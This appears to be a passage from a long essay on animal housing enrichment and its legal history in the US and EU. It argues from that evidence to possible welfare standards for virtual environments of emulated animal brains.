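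Only 35 per cent of the studies reported that the people measuring the outcomes did not know how the animals had been housed. Over half of those with group-housed animals analysed each animal as an independent data point when they should have used the cage. Some small studies reported very large effects, which suggests publication bias. The main results held when Cait and colleagues reanalysed the data to allow for these problems, and the effects seem too large for lack of blinding to explain.

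The studies' implications for enrichment in general are less certain. A running wheel was the enriched animals' only relevant advantage in 78 of the 160 disease studies that the team could classify by type of enrichment, and in 23 of the 34 mortality studies. Much of the evidence may therefore concern exercise. Cait and colleagues conclude that conventional housing causes distress, which other research on rodents makes plausible, but a sedentary animal could become ill without being distressed. The team found no clear difference between kinds of enrichment, though two thirds of the studies did not adequately describe their conventional cages.

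### Harmless to data, or better for it?

People often merge the claim that enrichment does not spoil data with the claim that it improves data.

The first claim has good support from the experiments on female mice and from Cait and colleagues, who found no significant difference in variability between conventional and enriched housing. About two thirds of their animals were male. Enrichment does change averages, so a laboratory that improves its cages may be unable to compare new results directly with old ones, which is a real problem, but mainly at the time of the change.

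The second claim is harder to defend. If enrichment leaves variability unchanged, it does not make experiments more precise. The research on deliberate variation supports varied housing, not necessarily richer housing, so it does not show that enrichment makes experiments more reproducible. Würbel even suggested to Katsnelson that an experiment might include both enriched and standard cages, which would leave some animals in the worse housing. Laboratories can avoid this by varying the kind of enrichment, as Richter and colleagues did in 2011.

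Enrichment might still make results more relevant to people. Cait and colleagues cite a growth factor that helps rats recover from stroke only if they have better housing, and flu vaccines that work much better in well-housed mice. Some antioxidant effects of resveratrol, a compound studied for extending life, weaken or disappear in better-housed mice. In *Interaction of genotype and environment*, Turner and Burne (2013) report that enrichment delays symptoms in mice with the Huntington's disease mutation. In *Implications of stress for animal welfare and animal-based research*, Wolfensohn, Baumans and colleagues (2025) warn more generally that stress can confound results.

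These examples show that housing can change a study's conclusion, but not that enriched animals usually predict human responses better. Cait and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not settle this. A drug that works only in animals kept in barren cages might still be useful for patients who are stressed and sedentary.

### Identical copies in an identical box

Emulations would allow far more uniformity than any animal laboratory can achieve. Applying the argument to them is an inference.

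Suppose a laboratory scans one mouse, makes 200 copies of its emulation, puts each in an identical empty virtual box and gives half of them a simulated drug. If the software contains no randomness, all the treated copies behave identically, and so do all the untreated ones, so one copy of each kind would provide as much information as all 200. Another laboratory that runs the same files will get the same result.

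That result might still not hold anywhere else, because it comes from one mouse in one box. Würbel told Katsnelson that with no variation, "every experiment turns into a single case study". Treating the copies as separate animals in a statistical test would be badly misleading, because without variation within groups even a trivial difference would look certain. Random noise in the simulated neurons would create some variation, but only between runs of the same mouse, not between different mice. The 2004 experiment showed that even inbred mice in the same housing differ considerably, and copying removes those differences.

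A defender of emulation could reply that software makes it easy to vary conditions systematically. The laboratory could run the same saved mouse in many worlds, with and without the drug. If it chose ten features of the world and gave each two settings, it would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 worlds and need 2,048 runs. Few laboratories could do that with live mice, and none could use the same untreated mouse in every condition. In the earlier example, the laboratory would find that the drug works only in barren surroundings.

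This is a good reply about surroundings, but running one emulation in a thousand virtual worlds still tests only one brain. The laboratory would have to scan more mice to learn whether others respond in the same way. Programmers can also vary only the features they think of. Richter and colleagues chose two sensible factors to vary in 2011 and still did not capture what made six real laboratories differ. With emulations, some of the hidden differences would probably lie in the models themselves, such as how a team estimated synaptic strengths or built the simulated body. Repeating the experiment with independently built emulations would be a better test than running the same emulation in more worlds.

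If the emulation has a mind, the 2,048 runs could also mean 2,048 animals' worth of experience, some of it unpleasant. The laboratory could reduce any harm to welfare by testing a well-chosen fraction of the combinations and leaving out barren worlds unless it wanted to study deprivation.

A laboratory running emulated minds would have little reason to use a barren world for the sake of uniformity. A virtual nest needs no cleaning, and the operator can see inside it. Another laboratory can reproduce a complicated world exactly, including its apparently random events, by using the same files and the same starting value for the random number generator.

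## How enrichment became a legal requirement

The United States and the European Union both require enrichment for some captive animals. The American requirement first covered monkeys and still excludes most laboratory rats and mice. European law covers more species and requires laboratories to give animals both richer surroundings and some control over their environment. None of the main binding rules explicitly requires novelty.

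### A duty to promote monkeys' well-being

The American requirement resulted more from scandal than from experiments on enrichment. In 1981 the activist Alex Pacheco exposed the filthy conditions of 17 monkeys at a laboratory in Silver Spring, Maryland, and Congress spent several years debating laboratory care. In December 1985 it amended the Animal Welfare Act, the main federal law on animals in laboratories and zoos. The amendments required the Department of Agriculture to write standards for exercising dogs and for giving primates the surroundings they need for their "psychological well-being".

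Congress did not define psychological well-being or explain how to measure it, leaving both tasks to the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). According to APHIS's *Animal Welfare; Standards* (1991), the agency published a proposal in March 1989, received 10,686 comments and published a revised version in August 1990. The revision drew another 11,932 comments. The general public, including animal protection groups, sent 10,051 of them, researchers sent 1,372, and dealers and exhibitors sent 509. The final rule appeared in February 1991. Facilities had until August, more than five and a half years after Congress acted, to put their plans for primates into effect.

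The rule, *Environment enhancement to promote psychological well-being* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), requires dealers, exhibitors and research facilities to write and follow a plan for improving their primates' environment. The plan must meet accepted professional standards, follow the veterinarian's directions and provide for the social needs of species that live in groups. Enclosures must give the animals ways to engage in behaviour that is normal for their species and causes no injury. The rule's examples are perches, swings, mirrors, objects to manipulate, varied food, feeding methods that involve foraging or a task, and contact with a familiar person.

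Some primates must receive special attention, including infants and any whose behaviour or appearance suggests distress. A keeper could therefore have to do more for a monkey that starts pacing. But a veterinarian can exempt a monkey for its health or well-being, and a laboratory's animal care committee can exempt one for scientific reasons, though it must review its exemptions at least once a year. In May 2025, this section of the Code of Federal Regulations still opened with the same words.

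### Fixed specifications or goals

People who commented on the rule disagreed about whether it should use engineering standards or performance standards. An engineering standard specifies what a facility must provide. For example, the same regulations require at least 0.4 square metres of floor and 76 cm of height for a monkey weighing between 3 and 10 kg, which anyone can check by measuring the cage. A performance standard sets a goal, such as letting the monkey forage, and lets the facility decide how to reach it.

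Those who wanted engineering standards feared that vague goals would create loopholes, and some doubted that researchers were competent to judge their own compliance. Their opponents argued that rigid specifications go out of date, suit some facilities badly and override professional judgement. Some members of Congress wrote to the White House budget office urging specific standards, but conferees later wrote in their report that they expected APHIS to use performance standards where these would not undermine minimum care or enforcement. APHIS combined the two, setting specifications where most animals' needs were similar and broader goals where they varied.

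The 1991 rule requires an enrichment plan, which is not quite either kind of standard. A full performance standard would require the monkeys to be doing well and provide some way to tell, but a facility could follow a professionally acceptable plan without ever checking whether its monkeys were better off. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, an American campaign group, challenged the rule for failing to set the minimum requirements that Congress had asked for. A federal judge agreed in 1996, but an appeals court upheld the rule in 2000.

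Facilities also needed help working out what a plan should contain. In 1998 the National Academies published a sample plan for a "University of the Southeast", labelled "not a blueprint!", presumably to discourage copying. The following year APHIS's *Animal Welfare; Draft Policy on Environment Enhancement for Nonhuman Primates* (1999) tried to clarify what a plan had to include. Some facilities had argued that their enrichment must be adequate because their primates showed no signs of distress. APHIS's *Final Report on Environmental Enhancement to Promote the Psychological Well-Being* (1999) rejects this as short-sighted, because the Act was not meant to have keepers wait until an animal showed distress before improving its environment. The research on motionless animals supports APHIS's position.

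### Left out: most rats and mice

Most experiments on enriched cages used rats and mice, yet the Animal Welfare Act does not protect most rats and mice in American laboratories. From the early 1970s the Department of Agriculture's regulations excluded rats, mice and birds. Campaigners sued, and in 2000 the department agreed to consider covering them. Congress prevented this in 2002 by amending the Act to exclude birds, rats of the genus *Rattus* and mice of the genus *Mus* that are bred for research. Rats and mice make up the great majority of laboratory mammals.

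Funding rules give many laboratory mice some protection. Institutions that receive money from the Public Health Service must follow its policy on vertebrates, which relies on the National Research Council's *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*. The 2011 edition recommends giving animals choices and some control over their environment. It also suggests rotating or replacing items for novelty, but warns that changing things too often may be stressful. These recommendations are closer to the science than anything in the 1991 rule. However, much of the guidance is worded as advice, and a private company without such funding has no legal duty to follow it.

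The 2002 exclusion applied only to birds bred for research, so the Act covered parrots in zoos and finches at dealers, but for two decades they had no standards of their own. According to the AFA, an organisation of bird keepers, two campaign groups sued the department, and after an appeals court's opinion in 2020, a lower court ordered it to write standards for these birds. APHIS's *Standards for Birds Not Bred for Use in Research* (2023) took effect in March 2023, and existing licence holders had to comply from that August.

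The enrichment section of the new rule, *Specifications for the Humane Handling, Care, Treatment, and Transportation of Birds* in the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats word for word the list of examples written for monkeys 32 years earlier, including perches, swings, mirrors and contact with a familiar person. The bird rule also requires a species-appropriate plan, suitable perches for birds that perch, and enough space for activities such as dust-bathing and foraging. It treats abnormal behaviour as a possible sign that a bird has too little space, a link that American law rarely makes.

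Coverage by the Act does not guarantee enrichment either. In January 2023, APHIS's *Wild and Exotic Animal Handling, Training of Personnel Involved With Public Handling* (2023) acknowledged that the existing requirements applied only to primates and marine mammals. It proposed extending enrichment to all regulated animals, possibly through performance standards and written plans. The Animal Legal Defense Fund (2023) called for better enrichment standards, but no general rule appears to have followed. APHIS's *USDA Seeks Public Input on Updating Dog Welfare Regulations* (2026) opened a review of exercise and socialization requirements for dogs, noting how far the science had advanced since the early 1990s. Scott-Reid (2026), in *Trump's 'New Era of Animal Welfare' Excludes Almost All Farm Animals*, points out that the administration's wider programme does little for the 10 billion land animals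 Americans farm for food each year.

### From "should" to "shall" in Europe

European rules for laboratory animals began as advice. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on animal experiments in 1986 and revised its housing guidelines, known as Appendix A, in 2006. The revised guidelines advised laboratories to give animals complex space and some control and choice.

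The EU turned much of this into law with Directive 2010/63/EU, which member states had to apply from 2013. Its Annex III requires that animals be "given a degree of control and choice over their environment" to reduce stress-induced behaviour. Laboratories must also extend the range of activities available to their animals, including exercise, foraging, manipulation and cognitive activities, and regularly review and update their enrichment strategies. The directive protects live vertebrates, including rats and mice, as well as cephalopods such as octopuses. Member states may allow exemptions for scientific, welfare or health reasons.

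The effect of the requirement for "sufficient complexity" on a cage depends on how people interpret it. Hobbiesiefken and colleagues consider it vague, and report that laboratories usually meet it for mice with bedding, nesting material and a shelter. Similar cages did not consistently reduce stereotypic behaviour in Bailoo and colleagues' experiment. The annex is much more precise about size, and sets a minimum floor area of 330 square centimetres for a mouse cage, slightly more than half a sheet of A4 paper.

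Expectations have risen somewhat, though. Hobbiesiefken and colleagues point out that researchers described nesting material and shelters as enrichment twenty years earlier but now regard them as normal. If a legal minimum is vague, it can rise with expectations without anyone amending the law.

A separate directive, 1999/22/EC, requires zoos to provide "species specific enrichment of the enclosures" but does not define enrichment. Britain has its own standards under the Zoo Licensing Act. In May 2025 the government published a revision that requires larger enclosures for elephants, among other changes, but zoos have until May 2027 to comply. As of December 2026 they are still working to the older standards, which call for furnishings such as branches, burrows and pools to encourage normal behaviour and minimise abnormal behaviour.

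### Straw for pigs, nests for hens

The EU's pig directive, 2008/120/EC, requires that pigs always have enough material to investigate and manipulate properly, "such as straw, hay, wood, sawdust, mushroom compost, peat". The goal helps to interpret the list, since a material that pigs cannot investigate or manipulate would not meet that goal. In 2016 the Commission added a non-binding recommendation that the material should be something pigs can eat, chew, investigate and manipulate, and that farmers should replace it regularly so that pigs stay interested.

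Scottish guidance from 2023 goes further in its wording. Wemelsfelder quotes it as calling for enough different materials to give pigs "an element of control and choice", and for regular rotation and renewal of those materials. Scotland's 2012 guidelines for cattle and sheep contain no section on enrichment.

Directive 1999/74/EC banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012 but allowed cages it called "enriched". These must have a nest, litter for pecking and scratching, 15 cm of perch for each hen, and at least 750 square centimetres per hen, about a fifth more than a sheet of A4. Hens are strongly motivated to nest and perch, so these additions matter to them. But "enriched" only means that the cage offers more than the barren cage it replaced, and the word could easily be mistaken for a judgement that the hens have enough.

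Campaigners also want an end to these cages. According to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026), Compassion in World Farming launched the End the Cage Age campaign in 2018, and nearly 1.4 million people signed its petition. In 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023 but did not, and the organisers took it to court. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled in their favour, but it did not order a ban. According to The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026), the court faulted the Commission for not updating its timetable.

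The Commission had already announced that new rules would come by the end of 2026 for hens and broiler chickens and by July 2027 for pigs. Ducks and rabbits, which the petition also covered, are not in the plan. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports that a leaked version gives egg producers a 12-year transition. If that transition is adopted, the last hens would leave their cages 22 years after the campaign began. As of December 2026, EU law still permits enriched cages.

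### Evidence about fur farms

Fur farming shows how scientific evidence reaches lawmakers and how it can then stall. A petition for an EU-wide ban on fur farming closed in 2023 with more than 1.5 million signatures. Before responding, the European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on animal welfare science, whether farmers could solve the main welfare problems in the cages they already use.

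*Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues, 2025) is EFSA's answer. María Díez-León, a co-author, had led the experiments on stereotypic mink. The panel started with a list of 33 ways an animal's welfare can suffer. Experts scored these for severity, duration and frequency, and kept the five most relevant for each species, or six for chinchillas. For each problem, they identified the causes and judged whether farmers could prevent or greatly reduce it.

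All the species had problems with restricted movement, being unable to explore or forage, and too little or too much sensory stimulation. Small, barren cages were a common cause. In most cases the panel concluded that farmers could neither prevent nor greatly reduce the problem in the current cages.

Current fox cages severely limit the size, number and type of objects a farmer can add. They are too small to hold what a fox would need to dig, climb and forage, so adding objects cannot solve the problem. Some smaller improvements are possible. A year-round nest box, cleaner surroundings and less handling would greatly reduce sensory overstimulation in raccoon dogs, and food with a better texture would allow mink to chew.

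Nielsen and colleagues also addressed stereotypic behaviour, because stakeholders had questioned its use as evidence. They concluded that abnormal behaviour signals compromised welfare, that its absence does not imply good welfare, and that assessors should interpret it in context alongside other measures. These conclusions agree well with Mason and Latham's findings about housing. The claim that abnormal behaviour signals compromised welfare is slightly too strong for an individual animal, which may still pace because of a cage it used to live in.

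The opinion has two main weaknesses. The experts decided by consensus what counted as "substantial" mitigation because the Commission had not defined it, and they had little or no information on fur animals in alternative systems. The opinion is therefore better evidence that current cages are inadequate than that any particular larger enclosure would be adequate. The enriched mink in Díez-León's mating experiment performed little stereotypic behaviour, which gives some reason for optimism. But they had extra space as well as enrichment, which is consistent with the panel's view that the existing cage is too small.

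So far the advice has not produced an EU rule. The Commission had promised to announce by March 2026 whether it would propose a ban or stricter welfare standards. Euractiv's *Des députés européens montent au créneau pour faire interdire les élevages* (2026) reports that six months later the Commission had announced nothing, and that members of the European Parliament were pressing for a ban. Others argue for a ban for reasons that have little to do with enrichment. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission delays proposal on fur ban amid Ombudsman inquiry on transparency* (2026), disease experts warn that viruses can spread among farmed mink and foxes and infect people.

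Individual countries have moved faster. Denmark decided to end mink farming, a decision Humane World for Animals welcomed in *Denmark pulls the plug on mink farming*. In November 2026, all 173 Bulgarian members of parliament who voted supported a ban on fur farming, according to *Bulgaria Votes to Ban Fur Farming* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026), though the law still had to be promulgated. Bulgaria's last fur farm had already closed, which probably made unanimity easier.

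### Richness, novelty and control in the rules

The table compares how the main texts deal with the three properties.

| Text | Binding? | Richness | Novelty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US primate rule | Yes | Means of expressing normal behaviour | Varied food, as an example | Not mentioned |
| US *Guide* | For institutions with certain federal funding, but largely worded as advice | Structures and resources for normal behaviour | Consider rotating items, but not too often | Choices and a degree of control |
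| EU laboratory directive | Yes | Space of sufficient complexity | Regular review of enrichment | A degree of control and choice |
| EU zoo directive | Yes | Enrichment suited to the species | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU pig directive | Yes | Enough material to manipulate | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU hen directive | Yes | Nest, litter and perch | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
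| Scottish pig guidance | No | Several different materials | Rotation and renewal | An element of control and choice |

All of these texts require or recommend richness in some form. Among the binding ones, only the EU laboratory directive explicitly requires control, and it requires only "a degree" of it, without specifying how much or over what. A mouse that can choose between its nest and the other end of the cage arguably has that much. The directive also comes closest to requiring novelty, but a laboratory could review its enrichment every year, change nothing, and still comply.

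This pattern may arise partly because richness is the easiest property to turn into a list. An inspector can see a perch at a glance but has to watch the cage over time to assess control or novelty. A shelter may offer both richness and control, but a list that includes "shelter" does not require that an animal can get into it before a more dominant cage mate does.

Lists can also make unequally effective kinds of enrichment look interchangeable. The American rule gives both mirrors and foraging as examples, although Duncan and Pillay found that feeding enrichment had much larger benefits on average than objects did. Wemelsfelder argues that objects have little lasting effect if the rest of a farm gives animals no scope to act on their own initiative. The American list contains only examples, so keepers are free to choose well, but buying a mirror is easier than redesigning how a monkey gets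 its food.

Abandoning lists altogether would be a mistake, because without them a barren cage could pass if its owner sincerely believed the animals were content. The pig directive has the better structure. It states a purpose, gives examples that serve it and requires enough material. Nobody has written an equivalent for animals' control over their surroundings, such as a requirement that an animal can always move away from a draught, a light or a cage mate.

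### A future rule for virtual environments

An emulated mouse would probably fall outside all these laws. The Animal Welfare Act defines its subjects as live or dead animals of certain kinds, and the EU laboratory directive protects live vertebrates and cephalopods. To cover emulations, lawmakers would have to extend these definitions or write a new law. Any lessons from this history for such a rule are inferences, and they apply only if some emulations can fare well or badly.

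Pressure to set standards for emulated animals would probably have to come from outside the laboratories. Campaigners, petitioners and litigants forced most of the changes described here, while scientists supplied evidence and sometimes opposed regulation. Emulated animals have no comparable movement behind them, and poor conditions on a server are harder to photograph than those in a cage.

Delay could also matter more for emulated minds. After Congress acted, it took over five and a half years for monkeys in the United States to be covered by a rule, and about 21 years for birds outside research. An emulated mouse running at 20 times normal speed would live through more than 110 years in the time the monkey rule took. It would make sense to agree on provisional standards before anyone builds such an emulation.

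Lawmakers in the United States began by protecting primates and excluded the rodents that laboratories use in the largest numbers. Researchers are likely to emulate small brains long before they can emulate a monkey's, and copying will make those emulations cheap and numerous, so a rule for emulations that started with primates would miss them.

If a rule only listed required virtual objects, an operator could comply just by copying a swing into the environment. But software makes the neglected properties, control and novelty, easier to check. It can record what an emulated mouse does, what happens next, and how often its surroundings change, so a rule could set requirements for both properties directly. Regulators would still have to decide which outcomes matter to a mouse and which changes it can notice, and they should expect to revise their first answers.

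## The argument from cages to virtual environments, premise by premise

Before anyone writes a rule for virtual environments, there has to be some reason to think that a bad one could harm its occupant. The research on cages offers a reason, in five premises:

1. Barren housing harms certain animals.
2. It harms them through the way their brains process what they sense and do.
3. A faithful emulation of such an animal reproduces that processing.
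4. If so, a barren virtual environment may harm the emulation in the same way.
5. Where harm is possible and people can avoid it, they should guard against it.

If all five premises hold, the virtual environments of faithful emulations should meet minimum standards. This argument requires only that the emulation may have a mind, whereas the narrower argument for agency depended on it having one. There is good evidence in mice, mink and several other species that barren housing does harm, so most of the doubt concerns the other premises.

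### The principle of analogy

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 framework for brain emulation, reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. His *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals, under which people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal and treat it accordingly. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* quotes the qualification that the principle applies "absent countervailing evidence".

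Sandberg also noticed early on that an emulation's surroundings could be a problem. Ars Technica lists "a blindingly monotonous environment" among the issues he considers. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, an account of one of his talks, mentions that online virtual worlds like Second Life might be too boring and need scaling up. These are reporters' summaries, and they don't explain how to tell when a world is too boring. The experiments on boredom and novelty do suggest how to test for this.

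The principle of analogy cannot set a housing standard by itself. Treating an emulated mouse like a real one could mean giving it what mice need, or giving it what laboratories usually give them. A nearly bare virtual box would satisfy the second reading. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* takes the principle to mean that virtual mistreatment would be as wrong as real mistreatment in a laboratory, but this does not settle what counts as mistreatment. Deciding that for housing requires evidence about cages.

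Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, suggests that something like the Three Rs might guide research on some digital creatures. Under these rules, scientists replace animals where they can, use fewer of them and reduce their suffering, partly through suitable housing and enrichment. Bostrom warns, however, that digital minds may differ from animal minds, so what suits animals may not suit them.

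### Harms that reach the brain through the body

Barren housing does some of its harm through the brain's processing, but probably not all of it.

The best evidence that processing matters comes from the experiments on yoked male rats, because control over the shocks protected rats only if their brains registered that control. The experiments used shocks, not bare cages, but boredom and frustration presumably work similarly, since they depend on what an animal senses, wants and can do.

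Other harms take a longer route. InSight+'s *In the future lab mice will live in computer chips not cages* mentions studies suggesting that enrichment may help rats' wounds to heal, which involves the immune system. Lack of exercise may also explain some of the illness in conventionally housed rodents. Whether such harms carry over depends on what the programmers simulate:

| Harm from barren housing | What the emulation must include for the harm to carry over |
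|---|---|
| Boredom and frustration | Brain circuits that register monotony or a blocked goal |
| Effects of stress hormones | A simulated body that releases them and neurons that respond |
| Poor wound healing | Simulated tissue that can be injured and repair itself |
| Effects of inactivity | Muscles and circulation that change with exercise |

Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether an emulation must cover the entire body and nervous system, or whether the brain or even one region would be enough. Hormones, ion concentrations and glial cells (brain cells other than neurons) might all be necessary, and Zanichelli and colleagues think only modelling and experiment can settle which are. The embodied emulation they outline receives body-wide signals such as hormones, as well as light and sound.

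An operator could prevent some harms by leaving out parts of the body. A mouse with no simulated immune system cannot get an infected wound. But omissions can also cause harm. Gut hormones help end an animal's hunger after a meal, so an emulated mouse without them might stay hungry however much it ate. To prevent such harms, a standard would have to cover the simulated body as well as its surroundings.

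### Copying the behaviour without the animal

A model can behave like a rat even if its internal processes are unlike a rat's. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a virtual rat that acquired rich behaviour through reinforcement learning, using an artificial network rather than a copied brain. It also describes an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if it is indistinguishable from its living counterpart when observed in a virtual environment. A network that had learned to imitate caged rats might pass this test, and even reproduce their pacing, without anything in it resembling frustration.

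*NeuroAI for AI Safety* also gives a stricter criterion, from Bostrom and Sandberg. In symbols, it is roughly:

|x̂(t) − x(t)| ≤ ε, for every time t after T₀

Here *x(t)* is the actual state of the brain and body, *x̂(t)* is the state the model predicts from their state at time *T₀*, and *ε* is the largest acceptable error. What the model must include depends on what *x* covers. If *x* covers only the firing of neurons and the position of the limbs, a model without any neuromodulators could meet the criterion for a while, although errors would probably build up as the real neuromodulators changed how the circuits responded.

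The criterion is also too strict for questions of welfare. *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011) discusses randomness in the brain as a possible obstacle to complete emulation. If two copies of an emulated mouse received different random noise, they would soon behave differently, but a bare box might still bore them both. The argument from cages only requires the emulation to respond to housing as mice typically do.

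No current model comes close to that for a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues scored simulations of several species from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No simulation scored highly on all ten, and some dimensions were missing from every simulation.

An unfaithful emulation could still be harmed, though. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Gizmodo quotes, warned that the first conscious machines could have all kinds of deficits and feel them. A model that reproduced a mouse's fear but not its ability to habituate could be worse off than the mouse. When Ars Technica asked Sandberg what would count as evidence against consciousness, he said that electrical activity unlike the animal's would suggest that the simulation was not close. He said that something like an epileptic seizure would also suggest there was probably no consciousness, but he found that case more worrying. If an emulation is a poor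 copy, the research on cages becomes a poor guide to what would harm it.

### Does feeling need a living body?

Even a perfect copy of a mouse's processing could not suffer if feeling requires something more than processing.

Functionalists think a state is pain because of what causes it and what it causes. Injury causes pain, and pain makes the animal pull away, guard the wound and avoid the place afterwards. On this view, an emulation that reproduced the whole pattern would be in pain. *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* relies on functionalism to argue that tormenting a human emulation would be wrong for the same reasons as tormenting a human, and concedes that readers who reject functionalism will not find the argument compelling.

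The main opposing view is that feeling depends on having a living body, because feelings such as hunger and fear are part of how an organism keeps itself alive. That process goes on in every cell. An emulated mouse has no metabolism to maintain. Its software may represent an empty stomach with a number, but nothing is short of energy. People who hold this view sometimes compare an emulation to a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet. Their opponents reply that a simulated calculator really does calculate, and that feeling is like calculation in this respect.

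The essay dismisses embodiment because physical sensations matter morally only through the mental states they produce. This claim is reasonable, but it does not answer the objection that without a living body there would be no mental states at all.

A narrower objection is that consciousness might depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. Chomanski (2022) describes this argument, by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Sims and Vulnerability*. If it is right, modellers would have to copy the brain in much finer detail than they now plan, perhaps below the level of the neuron.

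Experiments on mice are unlikely to settle any of this. Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that it may take a human emulation, because researchers could ask it whether it felt conscious or was in pain. Its answer would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the emulation reproduced the processing that makes a person say yes, it would say yes whether or not it felt anything.

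This uncertainty is why I claim only that the emulation *may* come to harm. Someone could reject even that claim only if they were nearly certain that feeling requires a living body, and I know of no evidence that justifies such confidence.

### What precaution costs

Bostrom imagines two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and hear what might be someone knocking inside. Because they aren't sure anyone is there, they release the gas. That would plainly be reckless, but waiting to check would take only a few minutes. Bostrom recommends precautions for digital minds especially where they are easy and inexpensive.

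A rough calculation shows how cost and uncertainty combine. Let *p* be the probability that a bare box harms an emulated mouse, *h* the size of the harm to each mouse, *n* the number of mice and *C* the cost of a better environment. The better environment is worth providing if

p × n × h > C

Suppose someone puts the chance that the relevant harm works through brain processing at 0.8, the chance that the emulation then reproduces that processing at 0.3, and the chance that such an emulation can feel at 0.5. These invented figures give a *p* of 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12, so the expected harm to 1,000 emulated mice equals that of 120 real mice in bare cages. A laboratory that would pay to spare 120 real mice should pay as much to spare the 1,000 emulated ones. Once it has written the code for a virtual nest, it can give one to every mouse, but a more detailed world takes computing power for each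 copy, so costs can also rise with the number of mice.

Heavier restrictions are harder to justify. An outright ban on emulations would forgo their benefits and, according to Chomanski, could push the work into black markets. The Harvard Political Review suggests that virtual research could spare many laboratory animals from suffering and would let scientists study thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones. But if virtual animals can suffer as much as real ones, this substitution could greatly increase suffering.

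### The September flies

The fly models that hobbyists connected to video games in September 2026 are a useful test, because they made some people uneasy. Mineault mentions a Reddit user who suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. Webb was also troubled, but because the connectome comes from a living animal and because there is a small chance that sentient software will one day descend from it. Stephen Downes, commenting on Webb, asks readers to imagine that the copied connectome was their cat's, their nephew's or their own.

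The argument from cages provides little support for protecting these flies, because its evidence that barren housing does harm comes mainly from mammals and birds. Most of the demonstrations also lack a complete loop from sensation to movement, so they do not reproduce the processing that the argument depends on. Even a committed functionalist therefore has good reason to doubt that playing Doom harms the flies.

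Unease is not good evidence of harm either. In the 1990s, players of the computer game Creatures raised animals called norns, each with a genome, organs, a neural network and a simulated biochemistry. *Artificial Life* reports that norns looked miserable when players mistreated them, and reprints a 1998 article about a man who enjoyed tormenting them. The norns' designers had decided what misery would look like, so a norn's appearance is very little evidence of whether it felt anything. The fly connectome comes from a real animal, but that does not make the model feel anything.

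Webb asks only that people begin to practise respect for such models in small ways before they emulate a cat, and does not want the experiments to stop. This takes almost no effort, so it is reasonable even if the virtual flies feel nothing. Compulsory housing standards for the flies would take more effort and might make later warnings about emulated mice easier to dismiss.

### Who would protect an emulated mouse?

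Chomanski argues that the safety of conscious emulations, or "sims", would depend more on institutions than on individual ethics. The argument starts from a definition of vulnerability, on which B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish, can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. An emulated mouse without a nest is vulnerable to its operator in this sense. It would be less vulnerable if several people could supply the nest, if it needed the nest less, or if rules limited the operator's freedom to refuse.

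In one of Chomanski's thought experiments, a genie offers Balthasar the chance to let a frozen embryo grow into a person, but with an implant that would let Balthasar alter that person's mind or kill them at will. Accepting would be permissible if everybody always acted justly, because Balthasar would never abuse the power, but wrong in a world of people who enjoy cruelty. The power is the same in both worlds, so whether it is permissible to create someone so vulnerable depends on what we can expect others to do.

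Most people are somewhere in between, and so are the officials who would supervise them. Chomanski therefore wants institutions that give supervisors a self-interested reason to protect sims, and doubts that existing institutions would do this. Interest groups could capture a licensing system. Researchers lack workable criteria for judging whether ethics review boards protect anyone. Some scholars think the American Animal Welfare Act is badly enforced, even for the animals it covers.

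Chomanski considers animal sims especially hard to protect because an emulated mouse, unlike human-like sims, could not earn money to pay competing agencies for protection. One proposal is to let other people sue on the animals' behalf and keep some of the damages. This would reward people for finding abuse, but also give them a financial interest in abuse taking place. Chomanski suggests that the insurers of the sims' creators might limit that temptation.

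Enrichment law has developed slowly, which supports much of this pessimism. But lawsuits could not replace standards, because a court would have to know what an emulated mouse is owed before it could find that an operator had withheld it. Secrecy may also be a bigger problem than Chomanski thinks. He expects emulations to require so many staff and resources that they would be hard to hide. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can already simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system, and if mouse emulations came to need that little hardware, inspectors could not find them all.

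### Changing the mouse instead of its world

An operator could avoid the problem by changing the animal. An emulated mouse that could not be bored would not need novelty, and an emulated polar bear without the urge to roam would not need space to roam. Sandberg told Live Science that researchers might deal with pain in a similar way, by giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

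The case for editing is stronger than it may sound. If a bare box harms a mouse only because the mouse wants something it cannot have, editing out the want ends the harm as surely as supplying the thing. The operator would not have to work out how much novelty is enough, and the edit would protect every later copy, including those whose owners provided no nest. Breeding has already changed some animals in ways that suit captivity, and laboratory rats tolerate novelty unusually well.

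Some unpleasant feelings may also be less useful to an emulation than to a living animal. A reader commenting on *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* points out that pain warns a living person of damage to the body, but an emulated person who understood their situation would see it as there only for realism. An emulated mouse may likewise have less need of pain to protect its paw, because an operator can restore the simulated paw from a file.

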